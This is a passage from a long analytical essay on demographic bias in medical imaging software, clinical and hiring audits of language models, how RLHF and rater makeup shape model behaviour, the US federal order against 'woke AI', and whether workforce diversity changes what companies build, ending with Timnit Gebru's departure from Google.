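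Such a gap can arise when software is trained on too few images of one group. In *Gender Imbalance in Medical Imaging Datasets Produces Biased Classifiers* (2020), Larrazabal and colleagues trained the same software on sets of X-rays with different proportions of women and men, and it did worse on whichever sex was underrepresented. But women made up more than 40 per cent of the patients in the collections that Seyyed-Kalantari's team used, so a shortage of women's X-rays probably doesn't explain much of the gap that team found.

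The labels are another possible cause. Programs extracted most of them from radiologists' written reports, so the software would learn any tendency of those radiologists to overlook disease in women. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) objected, in *Potential Sources of Dataset Bias Complicate Investigation of Underdiagnosis*, that the groups in these collections also differ in their illnesses and in how accurate their labels are, so a difference in error rates could come from the test cases rather than the software.

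Gichoya and colleagues (2022), in *AI Recognition of Patient Race in Medical Imaging*, found that software could also identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, which radiologists can't do. The researchers could not find out how the software did it. A classifier might therefore use race as a shortcut without anyone intending it.

Researchers have since tried to remove such shortcuts. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI in Real-World Generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) could close the gaps at the hospital whose data trained the software, but the fixes often failed on X-rays from other hospitals. In *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a newer kind of image model, trained on X-rays paired with reports. Across five collections of X-rays, it missed disease more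 often in disadvantaged groups, and more often still in people who belonged to two of them, such as Black women.

### Language models that advise on patients

Language models learn from text that includes a lot of biased medicine. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reviews an emergency department study in which 45 per cent of women received an opioid, against 56 per cent of men with similar pain scores. In a different study, half of the white medical students and junior doctors believed myths about how Black and white bodies differ, and those who did judged a Black patient to be in less pain than a white patient.

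Researchers test a model for racial or sex bias by giving it the same case several times and changing only the patient's race or sex. Early models often failed these tests. GPT-2 and GPT-3 recommended different pain treatment for different groups, and commercial models in 2023 repeated discredited ideas about race. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a 2025 review, called the biases "pervasive".

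In the largest such test, published in April 2025, Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 versions of the patient's background, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. According to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, a summary of the study from the New York hospital system Mount Sinai, models more often recommended scans such as CT or MRI for high-income patients and no further tests for low-income ones. Some also referred certain groups for mental health evaluations without a medical reason. Models more often sent Black patients to urgent care, a bias toward more care rather than less, which can mean needless procedures.

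Young and Matthews tested 17 models in November 2026, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen, some of them in several configurations. Each model assessed six cases prepared by the researchers and, in most configurations, 50 more written by a clinician. For each case, it rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and made a decision about opioids. The patient was a man or woman of one of four races, and the prompt either stated the patient's race and sex or implied them with a name such as Greg Baker.

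Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons with a white man, and 25 looked significant. With that many comparisons, some will look significant by chance, and none remained significant after a correction for their number. The largest difference in pain ratings on the clinician's cases was 0.17 points. Six differences remained significant under a weaker correction within a single model, and in all six the Black patient got a higher pain rating or an opioid more often. Differences between women and men on pain had no consistent direction.

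The choice of model affected the answers far more than the patient's identity did. On the clinician's cases, the share of answers recommending the high dose for the white man ranged from 6 per cent to 93 per cent across models. Changing one model's numerical precision and serving software raised that share by about 25 percentage points.

The study is reassuring about pain ratings but less so about opioids. On the clinician's cases, it could not rule out gaps of up to about 16 percentage points in who was offered an opioid. It also used a single rigid form of question, and a pilot shows that the wording matters. When the case included the patient's own rating, two of the four models repeated that number every time. A model that repeats the patient's rating can't underrate her pain, which is arguably better than what some doctors do, but the test then doesn't show how it would judge a patient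 who hadn't given a number.

Some of the alarming results in this field may be partly noise. Young and Matthews cite their earlier audit of five commercial models, in which swapping the patient's sex changed between 9.9 and 43.8 per cent of triage decisions. Other researchers found that models changed between 2.5 and 23.7 per cent of their decisions when given the same prompt again. If a model changes 15 per cent of its ratings when a male patient becomes female, and 12 per cent when the prompt stays the same, the swap may explain only about 3 percentage points. Audits that report only the first figure can't separate the effect of the swap from noise.

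A model that ignores the word "Black" can still treat Black patients worse. One audit that checked decisions against what later happened to patients found harmful changes when the notes mentioned homelessness, substance use or a psychiatric history, but not when they mentioned race, language or insurance. If Black patients' notes mention homelessness more often, a model that passes every test that changes only the patient's race will still give them worse advice on average. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) looks for this by adding one such detail at a time to an emergency case, after telling the model to consider only clinical severity.

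Results also vary with the task. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a 2025 test of three Chinese models, found that Qwen suggested women needed less pain medication. Young and Matthews found no significant gap for women in the newer Qwen models, but the two tests used different versions and questions. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives four models cases in which the patient's sex is irrelevant and makes them guess it. In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (2026), Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues test models on a journal's published puzzle cases and ask whether changing the prompt reduces bias.

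None of these studies has data on the companies' staff, but the models in Young and Matthews's test come from companies with very different workforces. Four of the six differences in favour of Black patients came from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that presumably employs very few Black engineers. That doesn't fit the idea that models favour people like their builders, but four small differences are weak evidence either way.

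### Where a different team might have acted

The faults have different causes, and a different check would have exposed each one.

| System | Main cause | Check that exposes the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Care-management score | Label: cost in place of illness | Compare how ill Black and white patients are at the same score |
| Pulse oximeter | Device physics, and tests that allowed it | Compare readings with arterial blood in many people with dark skin |
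| Skin-image classifier | Data: few pictures of dark skin | Split the errors by skin tone |
| Chest X-ray classifier | Disputed: data, labels or differences between patients | Split missed diagnoses by group, with reliable labels |
| Language model | Data: the text it learned from | Swap race or sex, and also repeat the unchanged prompt |

Any competent team could run these checks, and some cost very little. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a 2025 study, describes a method that detects the biased cost label from 1,024 patient records, 3 per cent of those available. Young and Matthews spent less than $15 on the hosted models in their audit. So a lack of money or skill doesn't explain most of the delay. Somebody had to think the check was worth running, and a different team might have been more likely to think so.

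Buolamwini noticed a fault because a camera failed to find her face. Most of these medical faults are harder to notice. An engineer with dark skin who clips an oximeter to her finger will probably see 97 or 98, a believable number, and the dangerous errors occur when oxygen is low. She would need an arterial blood sample to know that the reading was wrong. Denise would not know that Carol had been offered a nurse. A woman can't tell from her own X-ray that the software misses disease more often in women. A builder who tried all five systems on herself would probably notice a fault only in the skin classifier, for example if it labeled a harmless mole on her arm as cancer.

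For the others, a builder's background could at most have prompted a question, most plausibly about the choice of cost as the label. Someone whose relatives put off treatment because they couldn't get time off work, or didn't trust the hospital, might have doubted that low medical costs mean good health. But researchers had known for at least two decades that Black patients receive less care for the same need, so a health economist of any race could have raised the same doubt. In the experiment with 400 engineers, women and minority engineers were no better than others at avoiding bias in a table of data, and insurance claims data looks much the same.

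The oximeter's fault persisted for decades after its discovery, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain why it lasted. An engineer who objected would have had to persuade her company to pay for a larger test than the regulator asked for or its competitors ran. Changing the regulator's testing rule would probably have done more than changing the engineering team. A more diverse group of officials might have changed the rule sooner, though there is no evidence on that.

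A team that looked earlier for the gap in chest X-ray systems would still have struggled to close it at other hospitals. Language model makers did not write most of the text their models learned from, so a team of any makeup would have started with much the same material, though it could have tested sooner for bias in pain care.

### Doctors who resemble their patients

Nobody has compared medical software built by different kinds of team, so the nearest evidence comes from doctors. The strongest is a randomised trial, *Does Diversity Matter for Health?* (2019), by Alsan, Garrick and Graziani. They recruited about 1,300 Black men in Oakland, California, many of them at barbershops, and opened a clinic offering free checks. They randomly assigned each man to a Black or a non-Black male doctor. Each man saw a photograph of his doctor and chose which services he wanted, such as a flu vaccination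 or tests for diabetes and cholesterol. He then met the doctor and could change his choices.

When the men had seen only a photograph of their doctor, they chose similar services whether or not he was Black. After the meeting, those with Black doctors were more likely to accept each service, especially those that involved a needle. They were about 50% more likely to accept the diabetes test. Because the difference appeared only after the two men had talked, Alsan and colleagues think better communication explains most of it. Patients also told Black doctors about more of their other health problems. The study's main weakness is that it had only 14 doctors, six of them Black, so a few unusually persuasive ones could have influenced the result.

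*Physician–Patient Racial Concordance and Disparities in Birthing Mortality for Newborns* (Greenwood et al., 2020) had suggested that matching patients with doctors of their own race could even save lives. It covered 1.8 million births in Florida hospitals between 1992 and 2015. Black babies died much more often than white babies, but the gap was about half as large when the doctor in charge was Black.

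Borjas and VerBruggen (2024) reanalysed the same records in *Physician–Patient Racial Concordance and Newborn Mortality*. The original study had adjusted for 65 common conditions but not for very low birth weight (below 1,500 grams), which doctors record under many separate, rarer codes. When they adjusted for it, the benefit of having a Black doctor shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

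An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 20 per cent of very small babies die and 0.2 per cent of the others, whoever the doctor is. White doctors treat 10,000 Black babies, of whom 300 are very small, and Black doctors treat 10,000, of whom 100 are very small. The expected deaths are

White doctors: (300 × 0.2) + (9,700 × 0.002) ≈ 79.

Black doctors: (100 × 0.2) + (9,900 × 0.002) ≈ 40.

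If hospitals send the most fragile babies to specialists, and most of the specialists are white, a raw comparison can show a death rate half as high with Black doctors even when every doctor is equally good. The reanalysis found little evidence in these records that matching newborns with doctors of their own race helps them, but it doesn't rule out a benefit.

The Oakland result is much more secure, but it applies only partly to people who build software. The Black doctors there achieved more by talking to patients, and engineers rarely meet the people who use their software. The closest equivalent in a company is a researcher who interviews patients before and after a product's release. If a Black patient is more willing to tell a Black interviewer that she stopped using a symptom checker because it treated her as a drug-seeker, the company will learn of a fault it would otherwise have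 missed. Nobody has tested this with software, and the fault would remain unless the interviewer's report reached someone who could change the product.

Working with a more varied group of colleagues may also matter. Greenwood, Carnahan and Huang (2018), in *Patient–Physician Gender Concordance and Increased Mortality Among Female Heart Attack Patients*, found that women in Florida were less likely to survive a heart attack if a man treated them. Male doctors' female patients were more likely to survive if the doctors had treated more women or had more female colleagues. If working with women caused some of that improvement, a company could gain from a mixed team even when a man writes the code. But hospitals did not assign these patients to doctors at random, and the newborn study shows that an apparent benefit in Florida's hospital records can easily come from differences in which patients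 each doctor sees.

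## Whose judgements language models learn from

The way the Black doctors in Oakland talked to the men persuaded more of them to take a diabetes test. A language model learns much of how it talks from raters, the people who pick the better of two replies. Most raters work on contract, often in other countries, so the figures on who works at AI companies don't include them.

### From paired replies to a trained model

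OpenAI described the standard method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), its paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company started with GPT-3, which had learned to continue text from the internet. Raters wrote good replies to thousands of prompts, and the model learned to imitate those replies.

For each of about 33,000 prompts, a rater then ranked between four and nine replies from best to worst. Ranking four replies gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36. OpenAI used these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any reply. The difference between two replies' scores corresponds to the odds that a rater would prefer one to the other.

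In the last step, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, and the reward model scored the answers in place of a person. Training pushed the language model towards higher-scoring answers but penalised it for moving too far from how it behaved at the start of this step. Raters preferred the replies of a small InstructGPT model trained this way to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size.

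### How a 70 per cent majority can decide nearly every answer

Suppose a patient tells the symptom checker that she has stopped taking her blood pressure tablets. One reply tells her to start again today. The other first asks why she stopped. Of 100 raters, 70 prefer the blunt reply and 30 the gentle one, and before this training the model gives each reply half the time. In theory, training leads to

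odds of the blunt reply = starting odds × (70 ÷ 30)^(1 ÷ β),

where β is the strength of the penalty for straying. If β is 1, the model is blunt 70 per cent of the time, just as the raters would be. Developers usually set it much lower. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) puts the usual exponent at 10 or 100. With an exponent of 10 the odds are about 4,800 to 1, so the patient would get the gentle reply about twice in 10,000 tries. Real training may stop short of this limit, so a real model would probably vary more.

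This is acceptable when the 30 raters are wrong, for instance about whether crushing chest pain needs an ambulance, but it is a problem when they have good reasons for wanting something different.

It also means that adding a few raters from a neglected group may achieve almost nothing. Suppose Black raters choose the gentle reply over the blunt one 80 per cent of the time and other raters do so 25 per cent of the time (invented figures). The trained model is blunt 99.97 per cent of the time if one rater in ten is Black, and 99.7 per cent of the time if one in five is. It usually gives the gentle reply only when Black raters make up more than about 45 per cent of the pool. A company could match its raters to the American population and still have a model that hardly ever gives the reply most Black users want.

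*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) gives a general proof that a single reward model cannot match groups with conflicting preferences. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that the problem grows with the number of things people disagree about. If 70 per cent of users hold the majority preference on each of formality, length and bluntness, and these preferences are independent, a model that follows the majority gives only 34 per cent of users what they want on all three.

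The internet text a language model first learned from can sometimes affect its replies more than its raters' preferences do. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) analyses the case where the starting model nearly always gives one reply and β, which sets how closely training keeps the model to its starting behaviour, is 1. If 70 per cent of raters prefer a blunt reply but the starting model gives a gentle one 99 times in 100, the trained model is blunt only about 2 per cent of the time. The starting probabilities were often this lopsided in the Llama 2 model that the paper examines.

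### Who the raters are

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, 44 per cent were women, 53 per cent Southeast Asian, 32 per cent white and 10.5 per cent Black. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22 per cent, and Americans 17 per cent. About nine in ten had a degree, and nobody was 65 or older.

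Women made up 18 per cent of recent American hires as members of technical staff, but more than double that share of these raters. The Black share of raters, 10.5 per cent, also looks high beside the figures for technical staff, but it amounts to two people out of 19, and they may not have been American. So a company with few women engineers may have many women among the people who teach its model what a good answer is.

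These raters had limited influence because OpenAI's staff chose them and wrote their instructions. They favoured candidates who agreed with the company's researchers about which reply was better and which texts were sensitive, with a rough cut-off of 75 per cent agreement. The staff told raters to put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final tests. The screening may not have mattered much, since a separate group of unscreened raters liked the model's replies about equally well.

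OpenAI wanted raters who could recognise what would offend different groups. It said it could not legally choose contractors by demographic traits, so it asked candidates which groups' sensitivities they felt able to judge.

A head count of raters can also mislead. For *WebGPT* (2021), an earlier OpenAI model that searched the web, 56 contractors supplied the data, but five of them supplied about half. If half of the 56 were women, but the top five were all men and the others made equal numbers of judgements, women would have made about 27 per cent of the judgements. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI reported that the project's raters were more likely to be white and American, and argued that raters should include members of the groups a model will affect.

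Those disclosures are between four and six years old, and companies have since become more secretive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of general-purpose models on 100 kinds of disclosure, including the instructions they give to data workers. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, and OpenAI's score fell by 14 points. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Nobody outside the companies can say how many of the raters behind today's leading models are women, or Black, or American.

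### Whether it matters who they are

People disagree about what is offensive, partly because of their backgrounds. The best-studied example is African American English, a variety with its own grammar and pronunciation that many people who don't speak it hear as crude. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) cite research in which tweets in this dialect were more likely to be labelled offensive, and other research in which labellers' attitudes influenced their judgements of hate speech.

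Mire and colleagues then tested 17 reward models. They took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply, and translated everything into African American English using rules that speakers of the dialect had checked. An accurate reward model gives the better reply the higher score. All 17 were less accurate on the translated texts, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One prompt asked for the PIN of a partner's iPhone. A reward model correctly scored the refusal higher in mainstream English, but when the prompt became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it scored the reply that gave away the PIN higher.

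The reward models also gave the translated replies lower scores than the originals, but this may partly be because the text was unnatural. Speakers had rated the naturalness of some of the translation rules at only about 3 out of 5. On 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, nine of the 17 reward models significantly favoured African American English and six favoured mainstream English. That test was also limited, because the texts were not replies to anything.

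*The Dialect Tax* (2026) found that every reward model it tested preferred one dialect on some topics and the other dialect on others. Two versions of one developer's reward model leaned in opposite directions, depending on whether the underlying language model had already been trained to follow instructions. If raters simply disliked one dialect, one would expect a more consistent bias. Reward models are built from language models trained on far more text in mainstream English than in other dialects, so some of the bias probably comes from that training. Without records of who the raters were, nobody can separate the influence of the training text from that of the raters.

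Raters may affect a model's opinions as well as how it handles dialect. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared language models' answers to multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys with the answers of different groups of Americans. On most topics the models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Training on human feedback moved them towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. Every model represented people over 65, Mormons and widowed people poorly. A pool of young graduates like the InstructGPT raters would explain some of this. But most of the InstructGPT raters who were surveyed came from outside the United States, and it isn't obvious that a Bangladeshi graduate would push a model towards the views of wealthy Americans, so the staff's instructions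 to raters are at least as likely a cause.

Newer work suggests that raters' identity often matters less. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose between two courses of action in various situations, and their choices were consistent across all the demographic groups recorded. Perhaps identity matters much less for ordinary dilemmas than for insults and dialect, where people's experiences differ.

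Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many raters have no settled opinion to record. When the researchers removed the raters who contradicted themselves most, the majority's judgement of what was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. A company that checked only whether its raters were representative could miss this effect.

### Matched CVs with different names

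Hiring decisions should be a good place to see whether the people who train models passed on a preference for people like themselves. Researchers have adapted the matched-application experiments described earlier by replacing the employer with a language model. Workday's software already screens applicants for most of the largest American companies, and in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the company must face claims that it discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

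In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) built 24,024 matched pairs of applications for about 6,000 real job advertisements. One application in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other had a distinctively white name. Each of 14 models acted as a hiring manager and decided whether to offer a phone interview.

GPT-3.5, from 2023, chose white names 2.12 percentage points more often than Black names, almost exactly the gap that Kline, Rose and Walters found among large American employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, by 1.9 points, as one might expect after Amazon's experience with its CV-ranking tool. Ten of the 12 later models with complete results favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points.

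Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, got the opposite result for sex. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, for men and women of six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary. Every model gave the male versions a higher average estimate, by between 1.0 and 2.8 per cent. Differences by race were less consistent.

Other studies also differ on which groups models favour. Keita and colleagues describe two of them. In An and colleagues (2025), a GPT model scored women's CVs higher and Black men's lower. In Karvonen and Marks (2025), models favoured Black and female candidates once the prompt included realistic details about the job. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) found that models that match CVs to job descriptions favoured female names in only 11.1 per cent of cases. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in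 Japan, cites Wang and colleagues, who found that seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry.

| Study | What differed between the CVs | What the model produced | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Name | Yes or no to a phone interview | White and male names ahead in the 2023 model; Black and female names ahead, or no gap, in later ones |
| Keita and colleagues | Name, title, pronouns, memberships and descriptive words | Estimated salary | Men ahead in all five models |
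| An and colleagues | Name | Score for the CV | Women ahead, Black men behind |
| Karvonen and Marks | Race and sex | Decision to interview | Black and female candidates ahead by up to 12 points |

The age of the model explains only part of the conflict. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 was biased against men in every industry they tested, whereas Gao and colleagues found that it favoured men.

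The question put to the model seems to matter more. A model asked to estimate a salary has to predict what the market pays. American women earn less than men on average, so a lower estimate for a woman may accurately reflect an unfair market. A model asked for a yes or no has to judge what the employer should do. Models from the DeepSeek and Llama families appear in both recent studies, possibly in different versions. They picked women more often than men for interviews but estimated lower salaries for them. An employer that used one model for both jobs might interview 320 of 1,000 women and 300 of 1,000 men, then offer the women $1,200 less on a salary of $60,000.

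In the main experiment by Keita and colleagues, the male and female CVs differed in their descriptions as well as their names, titles and pronouns. The woman might be an "understanding" people manager and the man a "technical" lead, because people often describe women and men that way. In a smaller test on 300 CVs, the researchers varied the descriptions and the names separately. The male-sounding words raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter. A man's name, title and pronouns raised it in four of the eight. Where that effect was detectable, it explained between a third and three-fifths of the gap, so an audit that swaps only names would miss the rest.

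Prompts add more variation. Keita and colleagues mention a study in which models' acceptance rates for candidates shifted across 820 wordings of the same request. An employer can therefore learn little about its own system from a published audit, because that system will have its own prompt and question.

### What these results do to step 3

According to step 3, builders' attention to people like themselves is strong enough to show in the results. Read most simply, this means a mostly male company should produce a model that favours men. In the Gao study's interview results, the models from nearly every company favoured women instead. The three Chinese models, from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, favoured Black names more than every American model except a small Llama, and those companies are very unlikely to employ more Black engineers than the American ones.

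The timing also suggests that changes in staff don't explain the changes in the models. OpenAI's models favoured white names in 2023, slightly favoured Black names in 2024, and showed no gap in 2026. OpenAI publishes no staff figures, but workforces rarely change that fast. At Google, for example, women's share of technical staff rose by 3 percentage points in three years.

Gao and colleagues suspect that the later stages of training, in which developers correct what a model learned from the internet, are responsible. The order of events fits this explanation, but they did not test it. Their claim about 2023 also rests on a single model. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT on raters' judgements, it found no significant improvement over GPT-3 on two tests of bias, so such training does not reliably have this effect.

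One defence of step 3 is that favouring women in interview decisions differs from attending to their needs. A model can favour women's CVs and know little about menopause. That is fair, and the studies of patents and apps are better evidence about attention to women's needs. But anyone who defends step 3 this way must give up the claim that the makeup of the staff predicts which way a model's errors will go. The results also cast doubt on step 2. Mostly male teams apparently released models that put male applicants at a disadvantage, which they should have caught easily if builders readily notice faults that affect people like themselves. Perhaps they tested only for bias against women, because critics had accused them of it.

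### The American order against "woke AI"

Customers, like critics, can influence a model's values, and the largest customer, the US government, has tried to do so openly. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an order President Trump signed that July, directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be accurate and to admit uncertainty where the evidence is thin. "Ideological neutrality" forbids manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

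The order gives as examples one model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in pictures, and another that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but did so for other groups. At the signing, Trump said that "the American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

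The budget office followed the order with a more plainly worded memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which required agencies to put the principles into contracts and update their policies by 11 March 2026. Sellers must hand over a usage policy, a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. Agencies may also ask for the hidden instructions that steer a model and the results of bias tests. The memo expires after two years. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) noted that the word "woke" appears only in the name of the order.

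The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, took longer to settle its contract terms. Its March 2026 draft named diversity, equity and inclusion as a forbidden dogma. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, the June draft dropped that mention but required contractors to "ensure" compliance, while the March draft had asked only for commercial efforts. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to parts of it, as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns*.

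The final version, in force since 19 October, mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles". Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that contractors must make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. The government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time. The next day, the Pentagon issued its own memo, which makes compliance mandatory and supplies template contract language, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

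There is a reasonable case for the order. A government may decide what it buys, and an agency that asks about history should not get a picture of a Black Viking. The order's ban covers discrimination by race or sex, and the interview experiments show that some models discriminate this way, though usually slightly. An agency that screened applicants with one of those models would treat men or white people unfairly. The order also lets companies meet the second principle by disclosing their choices, and it does not apply to the private market.

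The case against it starts with its list of suspect ideas, which includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". If a model explains how hospital software passed over sick Black patients, its answer rests on a research finding, but an official could still call it ideological. The two principles would then conflict. In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, called the requirement technically and contractually unworkable. Hickok (2026) complained in Lawfare that oversight is instead too lax, because the budget office lets sellers evaluate themselves and hardly looks at existing contracts.

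The vagueness seems the more serious problem. A company that doesn't know which answers might lose it a contract has a reason to avoid the subject of race and sex altogether, even where the evidence is good. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final wording leaves some room for political misuse, but less than the drafts did.

It is too early to know whether the order has changed any model. Most of the swing that Gao and colleagues measured came before it, since the OpenAI model that slightly favoured Black names dates from July 2024, a year before Trump signed the order. The next OpenAI model in that series, from March 2026, favoured no group. The order may have caused that change, or OpenAI may have corrected the model on its own.

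## Whether hiring more women and Black workers would change what is built

Within three years, OpenAI's models changed which applicants they favoured, apparently without much change in who worked at the company. Companies can therefore change a system without changing their staff. Step 5 of the argument concerns whether changing the staff would improve the system.

Hiring more women and Black workers would change what is built only if the new workers could influence the company's decisions. Political theorists have argued for decades about the difference between presence and influence, because a parliament can include women and still do little for women.

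### Resembling a group and acting for it

Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) distinguishes descriptive from substantive representation. Descriptive representation means resembling the people represented, as when a Black legislator represents Black voters. Substantive representation means acting in their interests. Mansbridge's *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999) gives an example of descriptive representation without much substantive representation. In the 1970s New Hampshire had more women in its legislature than any other state, but most of them did not see themselves as acting for women. The job paid $200 a year and attracted many older homemakers with no ambition for a political career.

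Mansbridge's answer to her own question is "a contingent yes". When legislators only have to vote, she thinks incentives can replace shared identity, because a right-handed politician will support left-handers' interests if they can vote her out at the next election. But when a committee discusses the design of surgical instruments, a left-handed member can raise points that the others would not think of. Mansbridge expects shared identity to help discussion most when a group distrusts outsiders and tells them little, or when its interests are "uncrystallized", meaning that nobody has yet turned them into a demand that a politician could support or oppose.

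Customers can influence a product by choosing whether to buy it, much as voters influence politicians, but patients who use the symptom checker lack this influence because clinics buy it. Menopause is an example of an uncrystallised interest, since no clinic's contract mentions it and no test includes it. On Mansbridge's theory, hiring more women and Black workers should help most with choosing which problems to work on and hearing complaints, and least with faults the company has already measured, which a male manager can order his staff to fix.

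Evidence from politics supports part of this. In *“A Contingent ‘Yes’” Revisited*, Mansbridge (2023) cites an experiment by David Broockman in which Black legislators were more likely than others to answer Black people asking for help, even people outside their districts, who could not vote for them, so incentives alone don't explain the difference. But she accepts the political scientist Katherine Tate's point that Black and women legislators often moderate their demands to win re-election, and cannot overcome entrenched racism and sexism by themselves.

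### Who gets into the room

The people a company hires from a group may differ from the rest of that group. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, the philosopher Olúfémi Táíwò recalls a white journalist who offered to hand over a story because she had no idea what it was like to be Black. Táíwò was a professor and the child of skilled immigrants to the United States, and had not grown up in the kind of poor neighbourhood she had in mind. The advantages that made her likely to ask Táíwò also made Táíwò's life unlike the lives in the story.

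AI companies are even more selective, since research jobs often require a doctorate. A company that hires a Black researcher and relies on her to speak for Black patients may hear mainly about the problems of Black people with doctorates. Táíwò still thinks that such a person may know more than anyone else in the room, but that it is a mistake to defer to her and stop looking for the people outside it.

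A decision-maker of the same race as the people affected will not necessarily protect them. In 2014, Flint, Michigan, began taking its water from the Flint River, which exposed residents to lead. The emergency manager in charge of the switch was Black, like many of the residents. Residents got help by recruiting scientists with laboratories, distributing sample kits to neighbours and proving that the state's reassuring report was wrong.

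### Timnit Gebru and Google

Gebru, who had co-written Gender Shades, joined Google in September 2018. She co-led its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, an expert in software that describes images. The team of about a dozen was more diverse in sex, race and academic training than the rest of the company, according to *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021).

The team did change products. Gmail's Smart Reply, which suggests short answers to emails, tended to refer to an engineer as "he". A member of the team spoke privately with an engineer on the project, and Google eventually stopped the feature from using gendered pronouns. Google's cloud division adopted the team's Model Cards, documents that describe where a model works well and where it fails. The team also helped persuade Google to restrict its face recognition service to identifying public figures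 for vetted media customers. Microsoft and Amazon sold theirs for almost any purpose, so Google gave up possible revenue with this restriction.

Gebru believed that the team's diversity helped it spot problems that Google's largely white male workforce might overlook. That may be true, but finding such problems was also the team's job. Without a similar team of white men for comparison, nobody can tell how much the diversity helped.

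Their influence was limited. Mitchell sometimes wrote code for product teams herself, because Google didn't regularly assign engineers to do this. When 40 employees met in September 2020 to discuss the future of large language models, two other teams working on responsible AI attended, but Gebru's team wasn't invited.

Gebru, Mitchell, the linguist Emily Bender and several others then wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the risks of large language models. It warned about the energy used in training, training text too large to check for racist and sexist language, and fluent writing that could fool people. According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), one such model already powered Google's search engine.

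In late November an executive, Megan Kacholia, ordered Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru offered to take her own name off if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and how, and set up a more open process. Otherwise, she said, she would leave after making sure her team could cope. She also emailed an internal list for women, telling them to stop writing documents about diversity because nobody was accountable for the results. Women made up about 14 per cent of the organisation's recruits that year, she wrote, compared with 39 per cent of her own manager's, and he had "zero incentive" to do better than his colleagues. On 2 December Kacholia rejected the conditions, ended Gebru's employment at once and criticised parts of the email as unfit for a manager.

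Google says Gebru resigned. Jeff Dean, then head of its AI division, gave this account in an email to staff, which Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces alongside Gebru's. Dean wrote that reviewers normally had two weeks but had received this paper a day before its deadline, and that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. By this account, Gebru's conditions were an offer to leave, which Google accepted.

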